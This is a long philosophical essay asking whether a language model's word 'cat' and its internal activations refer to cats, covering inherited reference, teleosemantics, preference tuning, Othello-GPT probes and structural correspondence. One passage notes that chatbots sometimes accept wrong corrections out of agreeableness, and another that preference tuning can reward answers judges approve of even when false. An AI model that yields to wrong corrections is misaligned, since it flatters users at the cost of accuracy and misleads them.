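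They add that externalists choose convenient examples. The name "Peano" can be traced back to a person, but it is much less clear what "democracy" can be traced back to, or what "here" refers to when a model prints it. Some tokens aren't words at all. One tokeniser used with GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and people have no history of using "lessness" to refer to things. These points do little to weaken the externalist argument about cats, which are the sort of thing that externalist theories were designed for.

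Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with their position. If a model prints that Peano taught in Bologna, readers want to be able to call this false, which is difficult if "Peano" refers to nobody. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* something without the model referring to it. A model's summary of papers on electrons is about electrons because it would be about electrons if a person had written it. By the same reasoning, a model's advice on feeding kittens is about kittens. But this gives the text a subject by comparing it with human writing, and attributes nothing to the model's internal states.

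### Koch's argument from design

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to meet Kripke's condition without attributing intentions to models. He assumes for the sake of argument that they have no mental states, and asks what the condition is for. He answers that it ensures continuity between earlier and later uses of a word, and excludes cases like the aardvark.

Koch then separates learning a word from using it afterwards. People mostly use names automatically, so requiring a fresh intention every time would be too demanding. Once someone has learned a name, it is enough that she doesn't form an intention to use it differently. But when she learns it, something has to connect her future use with how others use it. For a person, this can be a general intention to use the name for whoever others use it for, even if she doesn't know who that is. For a language model, he argues, the design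 provides the connection. Pre-training makes the model use words as its training text does, so the words keep their referents.

Koch extends this argument from proper names to what he calls paradigm terms, a much larger group including words for natural and social kinds. "Cat" is plausibly one. On the usual externalist account, such a word applies to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples, even if speakers are badly wrong about what that kind is. Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. People would have had many false beliefs about cats, but they would still have been talking about cats. A text-only model has no samples of its own, but neither do most people who use the word "uranium". If inheritance works for "Peano", there is no obvious reason it should fail for "cat", although people probably never introduced "cat" in a single act of naming.

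In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green disputes the claim about design. He argues that models don't use words in just the same way as the people who wrote the text. They learn by building lists of numbers from the statistics of a corpus, which is probably not how children learn. Someone who calls a beach ball red may be looking at it, which a text-only model can't do. Some of the training text consists of apologies and warnings, but Koch doesn't claim that models can apologise or warn.

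These differences don't obviously affect reference. A colour-blind person can use "red" to refer to red, and a child can refer to cats before she knows how to apologise. Koch needs only the weaker claim that training keeps each word referring to the same thing. Green grants that a weaker claim might save the argument, but thinks it unnecessary.

His other objection is more troublesome. Intentions can be implicit, like those that guide someone's walking, and Koch doesn't consider whether using a name requires an implicit intention. Suppose a speaker sincerely said she had no intention of referring to anyone when she used the name "Barack Obama". People would start to doubt that she had referred to him, even though she hadn't intended to use the name differently either.

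Green prefers a simpler argument for the same conclusion. He borrows J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language, with some sensitivity to its grammar. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can perform this act if she knows that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. When she says it, "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that settles in the shape of the sentence contains no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so on this account their words have their usual meanings. The argument also covers words such as "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by naming anything.

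But sensitivity to grammar can't be enough for reference. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions have no connection with the world. The model would probably predict this language well and follow its grammar, but its output would refer to nothing. Green needs the model's words to belong to a language that people use to talk about things. A model's "cat" is presumably a word of English because the model was trained on English text, so his account depends on history too. *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (Koch 2025) offers a further defence of the Kripkean approach against Green's alternative.

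### Who could have the intention

Some critics argue that a language model's output has no meaning because no communicative intent lies behind it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made this argument in 2021, when they compared language models with parrots. Green replies that the argument confuses speaker meaning, which is what someone is trying to get across, with linguistic meaning, which is what the words conventionally mean. Someone who recites "Mbwa anabweka" to practise her accent isn't trying to tell anyone that a dog is barking, but that is still what the sentence means. The lack of communicative intent therefore rules out speaker meaning but not linguistic meaning.

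Kripke's condition requires less than communicative intent. A learner only has to intend that a word refer to whatever it refers to in her community. Mandelkern and Linzen add that this intention needn't be conscious, since young children refer to things without any idea of what a speech community is. They leave open whether a model could have an implicit intention of this sort. Models may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps them predict what the writers will say next, but Baggio and Murphy object that representing an intention isn't the same as having one. They are right, since a novelist can work out what a liar intends without lying.

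A model's own account of its intentions would be poor evidence. A chatbot asked what it means by "cat" may well answer that it means what everyone else means, but it could be imitating the many such answers people have written. Its response to correction would be more informative. A person who wants to use "beech" as others do will change her use when a botanist corrects her, and will usually keep using it correctly afterwards. Chatbots often accept corrections within a conversation, but they sometimes accept wrong ones too, which looks more like agreeableness than deference to the right people.

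If models lack the intention Kripke requires, their designers might have it. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but holds that its output can still have meaning and be true or false. His subtitle, *Design Intention and Derivative Reference*, indicates that he looks to the designers' intentions for an explanation. Engineers intend a chatbot's English to be English, and Kripke's condition is general enough that they don't need to have thought about cats in particular. But they don't usually have intentions about individual activation patterns, most of which they have never examined. Their intentions might therefore explain why the printed word "cat" refers to cats without giving any content to a cat-related activation.

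Users could also supply reference. If a user types that her cat Marmalade has stopped eating, the model's reply about "Marmalade" can take its referent from her. Koch allows for this kind of borrowing and notes that it normally ends with the chat, because most models don't learn permanently from what users type. Treating the output as English isn't enough to give it reference, because a reader could treat the ants' trail as English too.

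It isn't clear that anyone using a word has to intend to preserve its earlier reference. Grindrod cites the philosopher Emma Borg's point that intentions may explain how a convention began without being necessary every time someone follows it. The intention isn't sufficient either, since Polo had it in Evans's example and the name still changed its referent. The essential condition seems to be that the learner's use of a word follows earlier use, which people ordinarily ensure by having this intention. If that is right, Koch has a reasonable case that a model's word "cat" refers to cats.

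### From the word to the state behind it

Grindrod accepts that models use words meaningfully but denies that their internal states have content of their own. On his view, next-token prediction doesn't plausibly satisfy the conditions set by theories of mental content. The conditions for linguistic meaning are easier to satisfy because a speaker can rely on a language that already exists. Drawing on Evans's later work, he treats language models as only ever consumers of a naming practice, not producers. Producers have dealings with the thing itself and can add information about it, while consumers rely on what producers have passed on, as everyone now does with Aristotle.

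Several examples support his separation of words from mental states. The woman who reads French aloud from a phonetic script may say "chat", and the word refers to cats, but she has no thought about cats. Similarly, someone who knows no Swahili can say "mbwa", which refers to dogs, without thinking about dogs. Computer memory can store the sentence "The cat is on the mat" as a string of ones and zeros. One could say that part of the string refers to cats, since it encodes a word that does. But if the cat is in the garden, the memory isn't mistaken about where the cat is. A model's initial embedding for "cat" might refer to cats in this weak sense, because it encodes the token.

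Someone else chose the words in the phonetic script and the stored sentence, but nobody chose the words in a language model's answer to a new question about a sick cat. Something in the model must therefore explain why "cat" occurs there and "dog" doesn't. If a cat-related activation explains this, there is more reason to think that it shares the word's referent than that a code on a disk does.

Grindrod's own account gives another reason to move from words to states. Consumers of a name have to store some of the information that goes with it, and he thinks that models clearly do. Some tests, for example, require a model to classify "Barbara" as the name of a person and "NHS" as the name of an organisation. He acknowledges that this places a mentalistic condition on language users. Evans also allows that some of the information in a naming practice is false. The claim that cats always land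 on their feet is false only because it is about cats. So if a model has stored false information about cats, something inside it is apparently about cats. Grindrod could reply that what the model stores counts as false only when someone puts it into words, but then it is hard to see what storing the information amounts to.

Human thought seems to work in a similar way. After reading the article, Luke can wonder whether Peano was married. His thought is about Peano for the same reason his word is, and he had no thoughts about Peano before he learned the word. So people's internal states can inherit referents through language.

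But Luke could already think about many other things before he read the article. The intention to use a name as others do is itself a mental state with content, so a system with no such states can't acquire its first one by forming that intention. This is a serious limit, but it also creates a difficulty for critics who say that a model's states are all about text, because the intention to use "cat" as these writers use it is about a word and some writers, not about cats. If a model had representations of text and also something that worked like this intention, it could use them to refer to cats. Representations of text alone would not be enough, because a linguist can represent how people use a word without intending to use it that way herself.

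One way to test whether models only inherit reference is to look at new names, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss as the "novel reference problem" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Suppose a user describes a stray cat that sleeps in her shed, and the model suggests calling it Clement and then gives advice about Clement. No earlier writer used the name for that cat, so the model can't have inherited the name's referent. The model may be keeping track of the cat that the user described, which would favour the view that its states refer. But the user might have named the cat herself by accepting the suggestion. A better test would be a long conversation about several unnamed strays, in which the model introduces its own names and uses them consistently without help. Even then, a critic could say that it was keeping track of descriptions of cats rather than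 the cats themselves.

Inferring that a model's internal states refer to something because its words do is therefore unreliable in general, but fairly plausible for states that determine when the model uses a word. The inference depends on what the states do, which can't be determined from the word's history alone.

### Text written by other models

Suppose that people write about cats, a first model trains on their writing, and a second model trains on what the first one prints:

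cats → people's writing → first model → its output → second model

If the second model also trains on some human writing, the example isn't very difficult. Luke needed only one sentence to refer to Peano, so a tenth of the training text being human writing should be more than enough. A model that trains only on the output of other models is a harder case.

A strict Kripkean who requires an intention at every link, and thinks models have none, will say the chain broke at the first model, so neither model inherits reference. On Koch's view, each model's design preserves the referent, so the word can pass through both and still refer to cats. In either case, the second model may have much less information about cats than the first, since information tends to get lost along the way. But reference doesn't depend on the amount of information, as Luke shows. Almost all of the second model's information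 about cats could be wrong, and its word "cat" could still refer to them.

Inherited reference is less secure on Evans's theory. Consumers can keep a name in use without producers, as they have done with Aristotle's, but then nobody can check the practice against the thing named. If each model confused cats with foxes a little more than the one before, foxes might become the main source of what the models associate with "cat". The word would then have changed its referent, much as "Madagascar" did. This is unlikely as long as cat owners keep contributing to the training text.

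Models also make things up. Suppose the first model invents a breed called the Velden shorthair and describes it in detail. The second model learns this name the same way it learns "Siamese". Only "Siamese" has a history that leads back to real cats, since "Velden shorthair" began as the first model's mistake. But a researcher who compared the second model's activations for the two names might find no difference that shows which breed exists.

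Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that is as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia but has trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. An externalist should say that its word "cat" refers to nothing. But by an enormous coincidence it might have the same weights as a model that learned from people, and then the two would give identical answers to every question about cats. Externalists accept this kind of result, since Twin Earth already shows that people who are alike inside can refer to different things. It means, though, that inherited reference can't explain why one model gives better advice about a sick cat than another. The explanation has to come from what training has made each model's states do.

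## Whether training gives the states the function of tracking cats

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Philosophers of biology usually explain this by the heart's evolutionary history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, while the noise made no difference. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who did much to develop teleosemantics, explain representation in a similar way. Roughly, a state represents cats if evolution, learning or some similar process favoured states of that type because they carried information about cats.

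A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a man whose damaged pineal gland can't secrete the hormone melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands for doing so. Teleosemantics explains error in the same way, as Dretske did with the faulty doorbell. Even frequently mistaking foxes for cats therefore need not change what CAT is about.

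### What the toad's brain state is about

Toads snap at small, dark, moving things. Beside a pond these are mostly insects, but a toad will also snap at a pellet that someone rolls past it. Just before it snaps, a certain type of state occurs in its visual system:

insect → light → pattern on the retina → brain state → snap

An insect causes a pattern on a toad's retina, which causes a state inside the toad. A theory that considers only causes has trouble choosing which of these causes the state is about. History gives a reason to choose the insect, because snapping fed toads only when there was an insect behind the pattern. So the state is about something in front of the toad, not about its retina.

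Millikan and Neander disagree about what a toad's visual state represents when the toad snaps at prey. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. Snapping feeds the toad only if there is food in front of it, so the state represents food, and snapping at a pellet involves a mistake. Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to, which is size, contrast and movement. The system can't detect whether a thing is edible, so on her view the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. A pellet fits that description, so the state is correct even though the pellet doesn't feed the toad. She still holds that the state represents the object rather than the pattern on the retina, because the toad responds to the object by responding to the pattern, and not the other way round.

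This disagreement affects which question to ask about a language model. A follower of Millikan would ask what has to be true for the later layers that use a cat-related activation to do their job, and the answer might involve cats. A follower of Neander would ask what training shaped the activation to respond to, and an obvious answer is text about cats, unless responding to the text is a way of responding to cats.

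### Selection without reproduction

Gradient descent is not natural selection, since no population of models competes to leave offspring. But evolution can't directly explain many human representations either. For example, people can think about uranium, though thinking about it didn't help their ancestors survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several extensions of the theory. David Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things rather than others, even if nothing makes copies of itself. The brain may do this when it keeps some connections between neurons and loses others.

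Gradient descent fits Garson's description only loosely. It calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss, rather than trying random variants and discarding the worse ones. Reinforcement learning, a common method in post-training, is closer, because the model produces various answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Still, it isn't clear why teleosemantics should need discarded variants. It requires that a state exist because of what earlier states of its type did. If the weights behind a cat-related activation changed as they did because the activation improved the model's output, the explanation for the activation has that form. Cojocariu (2026) accepts in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that training involves genuine selection, but rejects the conclusion others draw from it.

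If a user writes about a new combination, such as a three-legged cat that is afraid of the toaster, the resulting activation may never have occurred in training, in which case training can't have favoured it. Millikan suggests that new items can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. If training favoured weights that combine information about an animal's body and habits, the new activation could inherit its function from those weights.

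A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post on the Brains Blog raised the opposite worry, that functions of this sort are too easy to acquire. Engineers adjust a simple controller, such as an oven thermostat, until its internal states guide it successfully. By the same reasoning, those states would have the function of carrying information about the oven. A teleosemanticist can accept this, since a system can represent an oven without having a mind, but then showing that a language model represents cats establishes less than it seems to.

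### Preference tuning and a question about lilies

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, which the causal chain through text makes fairly easy, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They take the central difficulty with the second condition from Patrick Butlin (2021), who asked whether a model's history involves the right sorts of things. A text-only model's history seems to hardly involve cats, although it often involves the word "cat".

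In reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. Ultimate functions are what the model is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and a heart helps by pumping blood. Similarly, a state could help a model predict tokens by tracking cats, and tracking cats would then be its function.

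Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a kind of post-training in which people compare a model's responses. In their example, judges consider only which of two responses is more truthful. Suppose the question is whether lilies are safe in a house with a cat. Response A warns that they are poisonous to cats, and response B calls them harmless. The judges choose A, which is true. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to reduce

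loss = −log σ(β[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]).

p(A) is the probability the model now gives to response A, and p₀(A) is the probability it gave before tuning. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. At the start, p equals p₀ for both responses, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracketed term becomes log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

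To achieve this, training changes how the model's activations affect its answers. Suppose one activation pattern carries information about what harms cats. Giving that pattern more influence makes A more probable, and also helps with other pairs of responses, about chocolate and antifreeze. Training favours the pattern because it carries this information, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account it acquires the function of carrying it. The pattern doesn't have to succeed every time to have this function. If it later leads the model to say that tulips are safe for cats, it has failed to perform its function, and so it misrepresents.

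Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world. Advice about a sick cat is helpful only if following it would help the cat. But they treat factual accuracy as the clearest case, and they say tuning for accuracy supports their conclusion only for the subjects it covered. If no judge ever compared answers about cats, one would have to argue that a function acquired through questions about dogs or medicine extends to cats.

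Grindrod objects that preference tuning is a marginal procedure. Models are already impressive after pre-training alone, so it would be odd if this late adjustment determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system's output is doesn't settle whether its states have content, because many simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

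The reply is fair, but a model probably has cat-related activations by the end of pre-training, so tuning can't explain why they are there. Tuning might explain why they remain. Natural selection can maintain an established trait by removing harmful mutations, and preference tuning could likewise maintain an activation if changes that spoiled it would have led to worse answers. This would have to be true of the cat-related activations in particular. Their survival alone doesn't show that it is, because tuning may not have affected them.

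### Approval and truth

Facts about cats affect training only through the judges' choice of response A, because cats don't appear in the formula for the loss. If the judges had believed that lilies were harmless, the same procedure would have made the false answer more probable.

Suppose the judges have true beliefs about 90 of every 100 questions they consider about cats. A state that tracked the facts perfectly would favour their chosen response 90 times, and one that tracked their beliefs would favour it 100 times, so training would select for the second. A critic can therefore say that the function of the model's states is to track what judges believe.

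A defender can appeal to the causes of the judges' beliefs. In the ordinary case, cats ate lilies and became ill, vets recorded it, and the judges read about it. The effect of lilies on cats then helps explain why training favoured the activation pattern. When the judges rely on a popular mistake, no such fact about cats explains their choice. So the training history does, in a sense, involve cats, at least for the many facts that people get right.

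But the comparison with the toad is imperfect. A retinal pattern was useful to a toad only when an insect caused it, but the judges' approval changes a model's weights in the same way whether or not the approved answer is true. The model's training history is therefore some reason to say that its states have the function of tracking cats rather than judges' beliefs about cats, though a much weaker one than the clear reason we have, from the toad's evolutionary history, to say that its states have the function of tracking insects rather than retinal patterns.

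The judges' instructions might settle the matter. If their employer told them to reward truth, rewarding a false answer is a mistake by the procedure's own standard. People's purposes can give functions to artefacts, as they do to doorbells. But the model's states would then be about cats partly because people intended the training to be about cats. Those intentions would need their own causal explanation, as the intentions of Dretske's teacher do.

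### Answers that a program checks

Developers also train models on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the correct one, or runs the model's code to see whether it passes a set of tests. In arithmetic, the reward therefore depends on whether the sum is right rather than on whether it persuades a human rater.

The change is smaller for facts about cats. A program can compare the model's answer about how many toes a cat normally has with a stored answer of eighteen, but a person supplied the stored answer, perhaps from a book. The human judgement now comes before the model's answer instead of after it. If someone had stored "twenty" by mistake, training would reward "twenty". Automatic checking removes the influence of raters' preference for confident or flattering prose, but training still rewards agreement with something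 people have written about cats.

A program could instead check answers against a cat's behaviour. For example, an owner could describe the weather and her cat's recent habits in writing, and a text-only model could output a probability p that the cat will come indoors before eight. An electronic cat flap would record whether it does. The model would score log p if the cat came in before eight and log(1 − p) if it didn't. If the cat comes in before eight on 70 per cent of such evenings, outputting 0.7 gives the best average score, even if the owner is certain that her cat is always home by seven.

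The model would still receive and produce only text, but training would favour states because they help it predict what a cat does. This would be a good answer to Butlin's question. It would also make the model comparable to the toad again, because an answer that the owner accepted but the cat flap's record contradicted would score poorly. So a model trained on text could still acquire states with functions that concern cats. This depends on whether cats' behaviour, or only what people say about it, determines which states training favours.

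### What prediction alone can select for

In pre-training, nobody judges the model's answers, and its predictions are scored only against text that someone wrote. Suppose 60 of every 100 sentences beginning "A purring cat is always" continue with "happy". The model then minimises its average loss by giving "happy" a probability of 0.6, even though cats sometimes purr when they are in pain. Where people's writing differs from the facts, training on prediction favours matching the writing.

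Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training concerns cases where tracking the facts is the best way to predict the text. There are usually far more descriptions of situations than situations. Three cats in a four-room house can be arranged in 4³ = 64 ways. If each arrangement has 10,000 descriptions, there are 640,000 descriptions. A model could store every description with its likely continuations, or it could work out which of the 64 arrangements a description fits and predict from that. The second method needs much less storage, and its advantage grows with the number of descriptions per arrangement. Since a model has a limited number of weights, training should often favour states that track the arrangement.

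They support this with the mathematical result that reducing next-token prediction loss is equivalent to compressing text more efficiently. If a structured world produced the text, the most efficient compression uses that structure. This shows why tracking the world would be useful to a model, but not that gradient descent will find such a solution, so the argument also needs evidence from trained models.

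### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so whether a later move is legal depends on many earlier moves.

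Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without giving it any description of the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein note that there are far too many possible positions to memorise, yet the model usually produced legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

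This result could also arise if the activations preserved only the list of moves and the probe had learned the rules and computed the board itself. The interventions on the activations count against this explanation. The researchers left the list of moves alone, and the model's predictions still changed to match the altered board. This happened even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model can't have copied from its training data.

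Neel Nanda and colleagues found later in 2023 that the activations classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training favoured these states because information about the board helped the model predict moves, so carrying that information is their function. A state that marks an opponent's disc as "mine" is wrong about the board, even if the model's next move is legal.

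Lin and colleagues complicated this account in 2024. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they found evidence that some of the model's success comes from a collection of heuristics alongside its model of the board. One heuristic might relate a recent move to a few neighbouring squares and ignore everything else. Also in 2024, Vafa and colleagues examined models trained on games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models can do well on existing tests while the coherence of their internal models varies.

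These findings don't refute the claim about function. A toad's visual system also relies on a fairly crude rule, and it can still have the function of detecting something. But if simple rules are enough to predict many legal moves, training put less pressure on the model to develop states that track the whole board. The fact that a probe can read the board from a state isn't enough to show that the state has the function of tracking it. The interventions are better evidence because they show that the model uses this information.

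### Why cats are harder than Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and excludes others. The list of moves also determines the board completely, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the colour of every square. A letter about a cat, by contrast, leaves the cat's location uncertain. Tracking the board in Othello is therefore the same as tracking what follows from the text, but tracking a cat can differ from tracking what follows from a text about it.

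Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case. A game has fixed pieces and positions, and each move is either legal or illegal. Ordinary writing has few such rules, so they expect pre-training to give states functions that concern the world only in limited areas. They also cite evidence that language models have activations that carry information about the things a text mentions and their relations, and that these activations affect the output. A model may therefore keep track of which cat is in the kitchen through a story. But it would do so just as well if the cats were invented, so it is unclear whether the state involved has the function of tracking cats or what the story implies.

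They suggest that a prompt can also set up a temporary task. For example, a user might list several cat breeds with their average weights and leave the last weight blank. The right answer depends on how heavy cats of that last breed are. As the model reads the examples, it may carry out something like a learning process, which the listed weights can guide. However, nothing corrects the model if it gets the last weight wrong, so this looks more like using an ability than acquiring a function through selection.

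For cats, then, the argument from pre-training is much weaker than the argument from preference tuning. The pre-training argument may apply to stable facts that people report correctly, such as that cats have claws, because a model that tracks these facts can predict many different sentences. But a state that tracked what people say about claws would have predicted those sentences just as well.

### Selection against what?

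Cojocariu accepts that training selects some internal states over others but asks, "selection against what?" A frog whose visual system often fires when no fly is there goes hungry. The world that the frog's states represent also determines whether it survives. A language model's states, by contrast, succeed or fail according to whether its text is suitable. The people who rate the text are in contact with the world, but the model receives only their judgements about text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from the raters'. In his view, teleosemanticists never had to state that the selected system must itself be in contact with what it represents, because animals always were.

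Sheepdogs are a counterexample to part of this argument. Breeders chose which dogs to breed largely by judging how well they handled sheep, so the dogs' reproduction depended on human approval. But a sheepdog's visual states are still about sheep. The standard of success therefore doesn't always have to come from a system's own needs. The more important difference between sheepdogs and language models is that the dogs were in a field with sheep while the breeders judged them. If that difference is what matters, Cojocariu's condition is a version of the demand for direct contact and needs its own argument. The first examples in teleosemantics met the condition, but that doesn't show that the theory depends on it.

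Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. If someone takes the fly away, the activity in the frog's visual system stops, whereas a model's states depend on what people wrote in the past. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a place where they would die. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it is trained on text by people who live on Mars.

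A teleosemanticist can describe this as an error. The model's states acquired their functions on Earth and now give false guidance on Mars, just as a frog's states would in a laboratory full of moving pellets. The advice about fresh air can be false only if it is about going outside, so the example seems to presuppose that at least the model's output has content. The example does show that a model with fixed weights can't respond to changes that nobody tells it about. A text-only model in a house with a cat, for instance, won't notice when the cat leaves the room. This seriously limits what the model can track at a given moment, but it affects general knowledge about cats much less.

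Part of the dispute is about teleosemantics itself. Cojocariu doubts that even the frog's states need content, and thinks the theory redescribes a connection that already exists between frog and fly. A reader who agrees with him about frogs won't be persuaded by the argument about language models. But someone who accepts that selection gives a frog's state its content, and denies that selection through text and raters can do the same, has to explain the difference. Cojocariu's best reason is that selection through text and raters can reward output that raters approve of even when it isn't true.

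### A model made by chance

Theories that rely on history have a notorious difficulty. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, known as Swampman, walks out of the swamp and seems to greet Davidson's friends. But it has never met them or learned any words, and it has no evolutionary history. On a strict teleosemantic theory, its brain states have no functions and therefore represent nothing.

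Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to language models. Suppose a computer sets a new model's weights at random, and they happen to exactly match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same warning about lilies. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained model's states can be about cats, while the random model's states are about nothing. Without a history of selection, there is no basis for counting some of the random model's outputs as successes and others as failures. A little further training could start to give its states functions.

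They also consider a model that has had only pre-training but ends up, by luck, with the same weights as one that has also had preference tuning. Because this model has a training history, its states would have whatever functions pre-training can give them, but not those that the other model's states acquired from the judges. So two models with identical weights could differ in how many of their states are about the world. An ordinary copy of a trained model's weights doesn't raise this problem, because the copy has those weights as a result of the original's training, much as a kitten has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

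Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the chance-made model would at first lack even a causal-informational connection with the world. It could gain one when a real cat first prompted someone to type it a question. But its history would still contain no reason for it to have states that respond in this way.

Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists don't regard such reactions as decisive because they see their theories as accounts of what thoughts really are. People who can recognise thoughts may not know this, just as people could recognise water long before they knew its chemical composition. The reaction may also be weaker for a language model formed by chance, since fewer people are confident that the trained one has thoughts.

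Another difficulty doesn't depend on that reaction, and inherited reference also faces it in the case of the model trained on ant trails. The chance-made model's advice is as good as the trained model's, and the obvious explanation is that its states are arranged in a way that fits the facts about cats. The trained model's states have the same arrangement, so the arrangement can also explain that model's good answers, while training explains how the model came to have it.

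## Whether internal structure can represent cats without a causal link

If the arrangement of a model's states explains its good advice about cats, it might also make those states represent cats. A street map represents a town partly because its lines cross where the streets cross. Structural theories extend this idea to minds. On the boldest version, a state can represent cats through its relations to other states, even if no cat helped cause it. If that version is correct, Premise 1 of the objection is false.

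These theories rely on structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. Distances between activations, for example, could match how closely animals are related. The distance between two activations x and y is

√((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …).

The table sets some invented distances beside the approximate time since each pair of animals last had a common ancestor.

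| Pair | Last common ancestor (million years ago) | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and lion | 11 | 2 |
| Cat and dog | 55 | 4 |
| Lion and dog | 55 | 5 |
| Lion and trout | 430 | 8 |
| Cat and trout | 430 | 9 |
| Dog and trout | 430 | 9 |

Whenever one pair of animals is more closely related than another, its activations are also closer together. The mapping therefore preserves the order of the relationships, but not exactly how close they are. People often write about cats and dogs together because both are pets, so a real model might place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "lion". Its activations would then match how people live with animals better than how animals evolved.

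### Evidence from colours, directions, places and dates

Some of the best-known tests for structural correspondence concern subjects other than animals, so applying the results to cats takes a further inference.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested 18 common English colour words on early language models such as BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. They put each word into 366 simple sentences and averaged the activations. They then ranked the pairs of colours by how similar the activations were, and again by how similar the colours look to people. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer reached 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on about 62 of every 100 comparisons, compared with 50 by chance.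 The match was modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros in which a single 1 marked a position. The prompt included examples of some compass directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. Its first answer was right 30 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for guessing among the eight directions, and its top three answers included the right one 60 per cent of the time. To check whether the model had memorised similar grids from the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the directions, for example by labelling east as north, and the results hardly changed (29 and 61 per cent). When they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations among the directions, the figures fell to 8 and 9 per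 cent. Colours showed the same pattern with lower scores. The smaller GPT-2 models mostly did little better than guessing.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for map-like structure in Llama-2 models. They fed the models 39,585 place names and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On the largest model, the probes reached 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes trained to predict the years in which historical figures died reached 0.84.

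A probe could score well even if the model had no map and only recorded which country each place is in. The probe could learn where the countries are and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence that the model represents space.

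In a smaller model, they also intervened on a single unit that responded to dates. When they held the unit at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous book, song or film appeared. So the model used at least some of this information.

### A simpler explanation from word statistics

Later work has made the probe results look less surprising. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the tests on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures using static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, which summarises the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, and a name gets the average of its words' lists. These vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

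The language models did considerably better, but Barenholtz found that their advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, neither method ordered places or people well. Some of the remaining advantage came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. When Barenholtz gave each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, the vectors did as well as the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death. He concludes that a successful probe can't by itself show that a model represents a property, though he leaves open what interventions might show.

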